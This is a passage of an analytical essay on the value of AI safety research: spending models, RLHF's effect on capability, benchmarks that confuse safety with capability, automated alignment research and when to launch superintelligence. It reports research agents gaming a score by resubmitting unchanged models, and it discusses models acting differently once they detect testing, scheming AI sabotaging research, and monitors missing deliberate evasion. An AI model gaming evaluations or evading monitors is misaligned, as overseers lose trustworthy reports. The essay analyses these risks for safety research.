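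At Jones's price, speeding up safety research by a month in the earlier example is worth about $3,100 per American, because it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.031 percentage points. This assumes the catastrophe kills everyone. Delaying AI by a month is worth the same, minus the value of the benefits people lose by waiting.

Jones's full model has people spend a share of GDP on safety every year for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The risk is

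δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is the share of GDP spent and a is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. To set a, Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is where the last dollar's reduction in risk is worth as much as the consumption people give up for it.

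| Change to Jones's baseline | Best yearly spending (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk without spending is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of it | 12.5 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

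The best amount to spend falls if money becomes less effective, because it buys less risk reduction, but also if money becomes more effective, because less of it is needed to remove most of the risk. In the model, the best amount is zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, typically when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

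The baseline result appears too high for its own assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, using the paper's figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption. This reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats spending as a share of a ten-year period. With both in the same units, the baseline risk of 1 percent justifies no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent, and the recommended amount reaches 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent.

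Many experts think the risk is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected model still supports spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent is justified in most of the cases he considers. But he told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

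### Safety research against bednets

Bednets save a life for about $5,500, according to GiveWell's average for past grants. In the earlier example, speeding up safety research by a month lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.031 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves about 2.5 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. Saving that many lives with bednets would cost $13.5 billion, if the cost per life stayed the same at that scale. Safety research therefore saves more lives per dollar if a month's speed-up costs less than $13.5 billion. The table shows how this break-even cost changes with the assumptions.

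| Assumptions | Highest worthwhile price for one month |
|---|---|
| Being ready cuts the risk by 5 percentage points | $13.5 billion |
| It cuts the risk by 1 point | $2.7 billion |
| It cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $270 million |
| 5 points, but only a 1 percent chance of being ready | $1 billion |
| 0.1 points and only a 1 percent chance of being ready | $20 million |

Nobody has measured how much it costs to speed up safety research by a month, and assumptions about it vary enormously. If the GDP in Jones's baseline is America's, about $29 trillion a year, the baseline implies that the first $1 million of spending reduces the risk of extinction by about 1 in 8 billion. That saves about one life in expectation, and spending the same money on malaria nets would save roughly 190 times as many.

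If returns to spending are logarithmic, an extra dollar helps a small field much more than a large one. In the example of a field that spends $2 billion in total by its deadline, an extra $1 million raises the chance of finishing in time by about 1 in 18,000. If finishing in time cuts the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, the extra $1 million reduces that risk by about 1 in 370,000. It then saves nearly 22,000 lives in expectation, at about $46 each, which is about 120 times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets save.

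The two assumptions about effectiveness differ by a factor of more than 20,000, far more than any plausible error in the price of nets. An extra $1 million for safety research does as much good as the same amount spent on nets if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 1 in 44 million. To achieve that reduction in the main deadline example, the money would have to bring safety research forward by a little over three minutes.

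## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: safety research that also speeds up capability

Some safety research makes AI systems more useful, which may also bring advanced AI closer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is useful for behaviour that people can recognise more easily than define, such as following an instruction as the user meant it.

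### From safety research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about the idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a system to take actions that people rated highly. RLHF was meant as a first step towards harder versions, in which AI would help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. His colleagues finished their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and others at OpenAI later applied the method to its products, including ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

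ChatGPT's success raised the question of whether this work had done more for capability than for safety. Christiano defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

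He thought the harm was modest for several reasons. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF added little to what companies could earn. Someone else would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Avoiding it would also have created an overhang, a gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed the gap.

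However, he argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, builds directly on RLHF. Working systems also let researchers test their predictions about what will go wrong.

Christiano added that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week wasn't a major harm, partly because so little work on AI risk happened in a typical week of 2018. That reason holds if the awakening also makes safety research grow sooner, since the week lost is then a quiet one from before the boom. But if safety research grows on its own schedule, the lost week comes just before advanced AI arrives, when far more people may be working on safety.

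### The critics' case

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and trained for conversation, and that the underlying model had improved.

The two then tried to convert the $10 billion into time. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would be aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and because Google and Microsoft had started to race. The commenter also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's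 impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF.

Comparing two OpenAI models might have helped settle this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest. Others pointed out that the models might also differ in their underlying data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The commenter then cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and poor training data could also explain Sydney's behaviour.

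Conjecture, an AI alignment company, made a more general case against Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that markets often miss obvious ideas, so researchers shouldn't assume that others will soon find what they have found. For example, chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason in steps) took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of users. Removing an overhang also means discovering capabilities faster, and nobody knows in advance which capabilities are safe. Since money and prestige already favour capability research, Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced it for the sake of safety.

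Conjecture also argued that a small gain early in exponential growth can bring dangerous AI significantly closer. This is true only if the gain makes later progress faster. If capability, measured on some scale, doubles every year, a 1 percent improvement today brings every later milestone forward by about five days. The effect could be much larger if the improvement attracts investment that raises the growth rate, as the critics believed ChatGPT had done.

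RLHF has since become a standard part of training commercial chatbots. This fits both Christiano's view that others would have adopted it and the critics' view that it was commercially important, but it doesn't show how long other companies would have taken without OpenAI's example. Christiano also thought that, without ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 would probably have shown the public what language models could do. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought public attention forward by no more than that. How much sooner advanced AI will arrive as a result is still a matter of judgment.

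### Months of safety against months of capability

Suppose a project brings safety research forward by *a* months and advanced AI forward by *c* months. If all that matters is whether safety research is finished before advanced AI arrives, as in the deadline formula, the project helps when *a* is larger than *c*.

A hypothetical project might advance safety research by three months and capability by two. Safety research would then gain one month relative to capability, which in the main deadline example raises the chance of being ready by about 0.6 percentage points. If the project instead advanced safety research by two months and capability by three, the chance would fall by the same amount.

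For RLHF, nearly all the argument was about *c*. If Christiano's work brought AI forward by four days, it only had to bring safety research forward by more than four days to be worthwhile. If it brought AI forward by four to eight weeks, as critics claimed, it had to bring safety research forward by at least one to two months. Christiano described the safety benefits without estimating them in months, so even agreeing on *c* wouldn't have settled the dispute.

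The bar is lower if better models speed up safety research. If each month of capability progress brings safety research forward by half a month, the project helps when *a* is more than half of *c*. The benefits of having advanced AI sooner would lower the bar further.

The calculation also has to account for what other developers would have done. Suppose advanced AI is ten years away at the present pace, and a safety project moves safety research ahead by three months but its methods also let capability researchers work 10 percent faster.

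| When others would have found the same methods | AI arrives sooner by | Net effect on safety's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.9 months | 7.9 months lost |
| After five years | 5.5 months | 2.5 months lost |
| After two years | 2.2 months | 0.8 months gained |
| After six months | 0.5 months | 2.5 months gained |

The project's benefits equal its harms if others would have found the methods two years and nine months later. The project's world gains a lead in capabilities until then, but the lead stops growing once capability research is faster in both worlds. If early success also attracts investment that wouldn't have come later, the lead keeps growing and the table understates the harm.

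The same correction applies to safety. If other researchers would soon have made two of the project's three months of safety progress, only one month counts. With a two-year lead on the capability methods, the project then does harm, because it speeds up safety by one month and capability by 2.2. A commenter similarly objected to Christiano's defence that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no net effect. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but this applies to the harms of the work as well as the benefits.

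Conjecture warned that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. If a hundred researchers each bring AI forward by four days, it arrives more than a year sooner. But their safety gains add up too. If the effects are additive, a hundred projects that each pass the test also pass it together. The main danger is then that each researcher underestimates *c* or overestimates *a*.

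### When systems seem safer

Safety research can do damage even if capability researchers learn nothing from it, because it can change what developers are willing to release. A cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies won't sell. If researchers fix that fault, the robot becomes profitable, and its maker has more reason and more money to build a stronger one.

Developers also hold back systems that they think might kill them. But they bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they are likely to accept more risk than society should. Suppose a developer will release any system with less than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe. Without further safety research, its new system has a 10 percent chance, so the developer holds it back. If safety research cuts that chance to 4 percent, the developer releases the system, and the research has raised the actual risk from zero to 4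 percent.

If the developer would have released the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 10 percent to 4. On balance, it reduces risk if the chance of a release without it was above 40 percent. (This assumes that an unreleased system does no harm and that nobody else releases a similar one.)

Research does more damage if it makes systems look safer than they are. Researchers might fix every visible fault in weak systems but leave one that appears only in stronger systems, for example once a system can tell that it is being tested. Developers would then move on to more powerful systems with false confidence. Some critics thought RLHF covered up problems in this way. Christiano answered that developers would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still study those problems by training models without RLHF.

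The effect on releases is most likely to outweigh the benefits when safety is all or nothing and far from finished, because a little more research then barely changes the chance of success.

Research on faults that annoy customers is also more likely to happen without a donor's money. A company that sells chatbots has good reason to stop them making racist remarks, and if a donor pays for that work, the company can spend the money it saves on capability. Companies have less reason to pay for general theory about how AI agents reason or interact, because everyone can use the results, so a donor who funds it is more likely to add research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. But if that theory turned out to be the last thing needed to make a nearly general AI profitable, the donor would also be responsible for more of the harm.

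### Whether tests can tell safety from capability

To estimate *a* and *c*, researchers need to measure safety separately from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks do this. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models on those tests. They compared this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

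Ren and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100 percent if the more capable of any two models is always safer, and −100 percent if the more capable one is always less safe. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
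|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| People's votes between chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Fairness in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −67% |
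| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score better on them and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are especially relevant to RLHF because they measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, which RLHF trains for.

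The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates errors in confidence had a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a model can improve its score without getting better at judging its own uncertainty.

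A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve anyway as models become more capable, so research on it may have a small *a* even if the property is important. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist or get worse with scale. Sycophancy is a candidate, since more capable models did worse on it, and the pattern was almost the same in models without chat training (−66 percent). A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, because a test that measures nothing useful would also have one.

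Later work has made safety look harder to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely reported test of bias, BBQ-accuracy, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had already found that part of BBQ had a 77 percent correlation with capability.

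Small samples can also suggest trade-offs that aren't there. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and take actions. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also found that a model could score 0.69 on one benchmark by calling everything unsafe, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested.

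The relationship between safety and capability also depends on the task. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and people's ratings of chatbots. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that more capable models were generally safer when operating computers, although capability alone wasn't enough to make them safe. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

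All these correlations compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. The spillover test depends on the effect of a particular project, so a better experiment would train the same model with and without a safety method and measure the difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced the agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. This suggests that developers can improve safety without an equal gain in capability.

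The same experiment could give a rough estimate of *c*. If leading models gain 12 points a year on a capability test and a safety method adds one point, the method is worth about a month of capability progress, before correcting for what others would have done. But this estimate would leave out the investment and competition that a more useful product attracts. In the case of ChatGPT, those effects were the main reason the critics' estimate was so much higher than Christiano's.

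## Automated research: whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capability work

Developers already use AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If this speeds up safety and capability research equally, safety research that would have finished after advanced AI arrived will still finish after it. Suppose safety research needs ten more years at today's pace and advanced AI needs five. If AI triples both paces, safety research takes three years and four months, and advanced AI takes one year and eight months. The gap shrinks from five years to one year and eight months, but advanced AI still arrives first. Safety research finishes first only if AI multiplies its pace by more than twice the factor for capability research.

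The required ratio is higher if AI starts speeding up research later. If both fields continue at today's pace for three years first, capability has two years of work left and safety has seven, so safety's multiplier has to be more than 3.5 times capability's. If the speedup starts after four years, safety's multiplier has to be more than six times capability's.

Speeding up safety and capability work equally also changes how much a month is worth. In the main deadline example, gaining a month adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that safety work is ready in time. If AI triples the pace of both from today, that chance stays at 34.5 percent, but the two dates move closer together, so a month adds about 1.8 points. A safety project that would have saved a month now saves about ten days, so its value stays the same. Delaying advanced AI by a month still gains a full month, so it becomes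 three times as valuable.

### Tasks that AI leaves to people

If AI does a share *s* of a field's work *k* times faster, and the rest continues at the old pace, the field's multiplier is

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The table shows what it implies.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Multiplier if AI is ten times faster | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
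|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Suppose AI can do 80 percent of capability work and 50 percent of safety work, both ten times faster. In the opening example, capability then takes 1.4 years and safety takes 5.5. To finish first, safety would need a multiplier above 7.1, which means AI would have to do about 96 percent of the safety work. (The formula assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. In practice, researchers can switch to methods that use more of what AI does well.)

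Anthropic, which develops Claude, says it has run into this law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and computing power may also become a tighter limit.

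The overall effect so far seems modest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is the company's own estimate for research as a whole. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code. If coding now took no time and nothing else had changed, a less than twofold speedup would mean coding had been less than half of the work.

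### Which areas speed up first

One researcher spent about a week forecasting the order in which ten areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speed-up. The forecast gives no dates. The researcher scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning AI is expected to speed up the area sooner. The scores average the researcher's judgments with those of three chatbots, giving more weight to the researcher's.

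The two factors with the largest weights are how easily researchers can check results and how much extra labour would help. The second depends on whether computing power is the real limit. The other factors are the need for insight, the length of tasks, the available data, companies' incentives, and the danger of sabotage by a scheming AI (one that secretly pursues its own goals).

| Research area | Kind | Ease of checking | Use for extra labour | Overall score |
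|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets models use tools) | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Producing training data | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training (training after the main run) | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (safeguards against scheming models) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
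| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Better algorithms for the main training run | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work beyond their ability) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The capability areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so the forecast is that most capability research will speed up first. The result depends heavily on the weights, which are guesses. Removing the factor for ease of checking leaves the two averages almost equal. Raising the weight on extra labour from 2.5 to about 5.4 would also close the gap. Removing the factor for the danger of scheming, which one commenter thought had too much influence, narrows the gap only from 1.24 points to 0.94.

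The same commenter doubted that capability research would stay easy to check. Once models do well on tasks that take a week, testing a better model on harder tasks takes even longer, so researchers must wait for results or find a quicker substitute. They already have one for the main training run, where they can measure how well a model predicts text. Efficiency research doesn't need a substitute because it holds capability constant, but other capability research increasingly will.

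Safety research has always relied on substitutes for the natural test of whether an AI is aligned, which would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. Nobody can safely try that. A forecaster asked whether safety simply had more easy gains left, because capability researchers had already learned most of what they could from short experiments. A commenter made a stronger claim, that many of safety's substitutes inherently take less time. If so, safety's disadvantage could shrink as models improve, even after researchers have used up the easy gains.

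Safety research would fall far behind if AI sped it up later than capability research. If capability research became ten times as fast in 2030 and safety research only in 2032, capability research would make twenty years of progress at today's pace in those two years, while safety research would make two.

### When the gap may be widest

Cotton-Barratt has tried to work out when such a gap would do the most damage. He uses the term "safety tax" for what developers have to invest to keep a technology safe as it becomes more powerful. For most technologies, the ability to make this investment has little to do with the technology itself. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or negotiate treaties. AI could help with both. The tax rises if AI automates capability research faster than safety research, and falls if the reverse happens.

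He expects the tax to be low for the first AI systems that roughly match people. Such a system would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research laboratory, because its developer would have far more resources and could watch for attempts. He also expects it to be fairly low for strong superintelligence, because weaker systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment by then. He expects the tax to peak in between, with mildly to moderately superintelligent AI.

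The gap between automation of safety research and automation of capability research is also most likely to open in that middle period, when AI may be superhuman in some fields and much weaker in others. Before then, people improve automation at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. Afterward, AI can probably do every kind of research well, and the balance depends mainly on how developers divide their computing power.

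On this argument alone, safety could just as easily be ahead. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability has the advantage because good measures of capability are easier to design and safety research may require a kind of philosophical judgment. He suspects that this advantage fades once AI understands a field well enough for its own judgment to serve as a measure. A commenter was less sure, putting the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30 or 40 percent, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in the overall picture.

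A hypothetical example shows why the middle period could matter most. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of capability research by 2 and safety research by 1.5 at first, by 20 and 5 in the middle period, and by 100 for both at the end. Measured in years of progress at today's pace, safety falls behind by half a year in each calendar year of the first period, by 15 years in each year of the middle period, and no further after that. Making automated safety research 20 percent faster would add less than four months of safety progress in each year of the first period, but a full year of progress in each year of the middle period.

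Much of that work has to happen beforehand. Researchers can build tests, datasets and detailed research plans for stronger models to use, though these may also help capability research. A developer could also reserve each new model for safety work during its first month. If the model made research ten times as fast, safety would gain ten months of progress at today's pace while capability continued at its old speed. Cotton-Barratt also wants political work now, so that developers can agree to accept a high safety tax later, for example by pacing development. He doesn't want to neglect the first human-level systems, since they bring the first serious risks.

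### Safety research with a score to improve

The most detailed test of automated safety research comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a method, train a small open model for about half an hour, and receive a score from three to five benchmarks. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and any method that significantly reduced the small model's general capability counted as a failure.

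For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they usually reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations too. Gains did not carry over when a method improved scores on only one benchmark, so choosing several good benchmarks was an important human contribution.

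Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had only one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, and choosing the highest score favours lucky ones. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

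This kind of search does seem cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost roughly $960 for 48 hours, not counting training hardware, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference, although all the agents had read the existing human literature.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had been working to raise that same test score, so the result doesn't show that it had nearly reproduced the full training.

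A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score, and none of the reported results came from cheating. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might miss one that tried harder.

The experiment shows that AI can do useful safety work, but it doesn't measure how much faster safety research becomes. It covers known failures with existing tests. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures might appear only after an AI has worked for days, and that finding them could take many long runs. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. That possibility weakens the argument that safety research can rely on shorter tests.

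### Research without a score

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results.

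The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed no help with the engineering except a fix for one bug in the software that ran them. Yet the researchers running the study rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

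A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also attempted one of the questions and failed in similar ways. Still, the study covers only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions themselves, knew that AI had written them. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which bears on safety. The other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Neither was about making frontier models more capable.

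The two studies used different tasks and software, but they suggest that an automated researcher does much better when someone has already decided how to score the answer. A field's multiplier may therefore depend on how much of its work already has a scoring method. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI could speed up most capability research without much judgment about what to study.

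Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes more work whose results are hard to measure. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and people may misjudge what the results imply about a powerful model.

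Automation could make mistakes in research harder to find. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose five tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is 0.03 percent if their errors are independent, but 20 percent if they all share one flaw. Developers who wrongly assume independence could confidently release a dangerous model, even if no agent was trying to deceive them.

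Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it would. Their argument implies that a count of finished studies can overstate how much AI speeds up safety research. If AI produces five times as many findings but people can correctly judge only twice as many as before, reliable safety research is only twice as fast.

### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. All the figures in this table come from the companies, and no outsider has verified them.

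| Reported result | Company | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude made code for training a small model run 52 times faster in April 2026, up from 3 times in May 2025 | Anthropic | Capability |
| Claude agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap in a safety problem, and two researchers closed 23 percent | Anthropic | Safety |
| Research staff estimated that AI let them produce four times as much (median of 130 people) | Anthropic | Both |
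| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026 | Anthropic | Both |
| Agents work 3.1 days for every day of human work | OpenAI | Both |
| People stepped in during over half of successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | OpenAI | Both |

The first two rows show strong results on both kinds of research, but in each case people had set the goal and scoring in advance. The safety problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, while the two researchers spent about a week. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

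Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than its staff's estimate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI automates research completely.

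The 26 percent figure is the share of work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack, and found no area where Claude works fully autonomously. A rise in this share doesn't show how much sooner the work gets done.

One published figure separates safety from other research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the computing power for the AI-driven work. If the first total includes the second, the share of computing power that went to AI-driven work was about twice as high in safety as in other research. This might mean that automation has gone further in safety,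 or only that large training runs, which AI doesn't drive, use much of the computing power for capability.

Outside measurements of capability don't yet show a clear acceleration. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's tests found faster progress in its recent models, but that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

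Safety research could fall far behind capability research even if AI automated 99 percent of research tasks. If safety makes up 6 percent of the tasks, the same as its share of Anthropic's computing power, and the remaining 1 percent are all safety tasks, people would still have to do a sixth of the safety work. Safety research could then become at most six times as fast, while human work would no longer limit the speed of capability research.

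## When to launch superintelligence: safety progress against the cost of waiting

If safety research is behind when a superintelligent system is ready, the developer can still choose to launch it later. Here the danger comes at launch, whereas the deadline formula placed it at the arrival of advanced AI. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but during that year people keep dying of causes the system might have prevented, and some other catastrophe could happen first.

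### When to stop waiting

In 2021, Damon Binder published a minimal model of when to launch superintelligence. He assumes that people could build a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity is permanently safe, and if it isn't, everyone dies. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

Let S be the chance that humanity survives until a given year without launching, and A the chance that a system launched in that year is aligned. The chance of a good outcome is then S × A. The background hazard, h, reduces S by a fraction h each year, while safety research raises A. If A′ is the yearly increase in A, waiting helps as long as

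A′/A > h.

The best time to launch is when the gain from further safety progress equals the cost of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes this as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If a year's research raises the chance of success from 50 to 52 percent, that is a proportional improvement of 4 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if the hazard is below 4 percent a year. The same two-point gain is only a 2.2 percent improvement when the chance of success is already 90 percent.

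Now suppose the risk of a failed launch, p, falls at a constant rate r. Since A is 1 − p, it rises by r × p a year, and the best time to launch is when

p = h / (h + r).

In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, so humanity should launch once the launch risk is down to about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that would take 39 years. If safety research made no progress, any constant background risk would favour launching, however dangerous the system, because humanity would otherwise certainly die out eventually.

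A government may face more danger than humanity does. If it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would launch superintelligence once the risk from launching fell to about 9 percent. Suppose a new safety technique cuts that risk from 12 percent to 5 percent. The government now launches instead of waiting, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk is 1 percent. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques can sometimes raise existential risk, much as a safety improvement can lead a developer to release a system it would have held back.

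### Why faster safety research can lengthen the wait

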